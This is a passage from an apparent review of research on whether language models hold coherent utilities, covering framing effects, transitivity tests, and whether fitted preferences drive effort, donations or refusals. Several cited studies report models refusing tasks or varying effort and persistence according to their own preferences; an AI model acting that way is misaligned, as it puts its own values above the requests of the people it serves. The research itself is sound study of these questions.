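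We can also offer the model a neutral answer. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives from the 11 countries in the exchange-rate analysis. On a four-point scale without a neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" in every comparison. Khan and colleagues conclude that the preferences we find largely result from how we ask.

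This is a serious problem for the claim that GPT-4o ranks nationalities, but it doesn't fully explain the exchange rates. A system that values all lives equally should save ten people rather than one, even when it has to choose. So a rate of ten to one is evidence that either nationality sometimes outweighs numbers in the model's answers or the fitted curves are misleading. Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate exchange rates, so we can't tell from their experiment which explanation is right.

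The evidence on wording is also mixed. Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, changed the option labels and placed them after long software-engineering prompts. For both GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities fitted to the different versions were highly correlated. Khan and colleagues gave opinion-survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of the answer's text, often shifted the results by more than the standard deviation between countries in human surveys. A ranking of 500 very different outcomes can stay much the same under changes that would alter an answer on a narrow topic. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) finds that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context, and therefore fits separate utilities for each context.

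### Harder tests of coherence

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that it is easy to fit a utility function to a fixed set of preferences, and ask whether the preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and made each one better or worse in small steps, which gave 100 "ladders" of seven versions each. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model's values are coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model choose it less often.

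They tested 16 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Given two versions from the same ladder, the models chose the better one 97% of the time on average. But when the versions were compared with other outcomes, only 59.5% of the ladders' win rates rose or stayed level at every step.

The Thurstonian model can't fit many of these failures, even with separate variances. Suppose a model chooses the better version over the worse one 98% of the time. It chooses the worse version over a third outcome 70% of the time, but chooses the better version over that same outcome only 50% of the time. Moderate transitivity, which the Thurstonian model must satisfy, requires the last figure to be at least 70%. The fitted model may still predict the winner correctly in most pairs, so a study that measures accuracy could easily miss these failures.

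The test is strict, because one small dip fails a ladder. If the true probability rises from 50% to 60%, 20 independent answers at each step will show a fall about a fifth of the time. Ajayi and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 0, which removes most of this randomness, so chance probably explains only some of the failures. The probabilities generally rose, and a ladder's steps helped to predict choices in held-out comparisons. The models therefore have a rough order of preference that is inconsistent in its details.

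Ajayi and colleagues did not find that coherence rises with scale:

| Model | Consistent ladders, reasoning off | Consistent ladders, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning before answering helped all four models, though it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. The smaller GPT-5.4 models may have learned from larger ones, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

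Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may switch between several orderings. In one of their tasks, the model has to choose which of two people a runaway car will kill. GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. No Thurstonian model can fit this cycle, but a mixture of rankings can.

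The main test by Chawla and colleagues found violations of strong transitivity in nearly every combination of model and task. Strong transitivity requires that if x beats y and y beats z, each at least half of the time, then x beats z at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the violations rule out a single ordering with noise, but that conclusion assumes the noise is the same for every option. If the variance of the noise differs between options, x can beat y 98% of the time and y can beat z 63% of the time, while x beats z only 75% of the time. Some of the violations may therefore fit the model that Mazeika and colleagues used.

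Mixtures of orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering, but the orderings do not necessarily represent different sets of values. Fitting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices took several orderings even for city populations. One placed Denver third in the country, and the most common placed it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion and point out that correlated errors could produce the same patterns as several orderings.

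*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a related test to a model's judgments about a person's preferences, such as those between flights or hotel rooms. It checks whether a single utility function in dollars can reproduce the model's answers to different types of question.

### Do models act on these utilities?

A fitted utility can predict answers to forced choices without influencing anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the preferences carry over to another type of question, but it does not show that they influence anything the model does besides answering questions.

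In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models preferred explaining concepts to giving relationship advice, for example, and more capable models had stronger and more coherent preferences. *Social Priors* uses a similar method but lets the model opt out, and sets the utility of opting out to zero. A negative utility therefore means that the model would usually rather opt out than do the task.

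In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models try harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model won. Other language models compared the texts without knowing which outcome the sponsor would fund.

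| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Explicit request for effort vs no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome vs no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The last row also shows that the models did not ignore the consequences of winning.

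One objection is that many of the less preferred outcomes were also good, such as saving the lives of people of another nationality. Someone who would rather save one group might work equally hard for either. But this doesn't explain why the models' work was no better when they were offered a preferred outcome than when they were offered none. The models may also have treated the sponsor as fictional. The result therefore counts against the idea that fitted utilities generally motivate effort, but leaves open whether they guide decisions that directly bring about an outcome.

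Other behaviour does seem to depend on preferences. Zhou and Ackerman report that Slama and colleagues (2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that when a task leads to a donation, how long models persist depends on who will receive it. To learn whether a model pursues an outcome, we therefore have to test several kinds of behaviour that could bring it about.

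### Inferring the reward used in training

We can also try to infer the reward used to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people's judgments provide a reward for the model's answers, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) treats a trained model's outputs as demonstrations and looks for a reward that separates non-toxic answers from toxic ones by the widest possible margin. The inferred rewards agreed closely with human judgments. But many other rewards also separate the two groups, so this agreement doesn't show that the method has found the one used in training.

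During this training, developers often penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The ideal result is then Ortega and Braun's softmax rule with the original model as the default policy. If we have the original model and know the strength of the penalty, we can compare the two models' probabilities to find the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt. This assumes that training has reached its optimum, which real training does only approximately.

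Even knowing the exact training reward might not be enough to work out what a model prefers. Wang and colleagues report that training objectives do not explain many of the preferences they found, including a preference for leisure.
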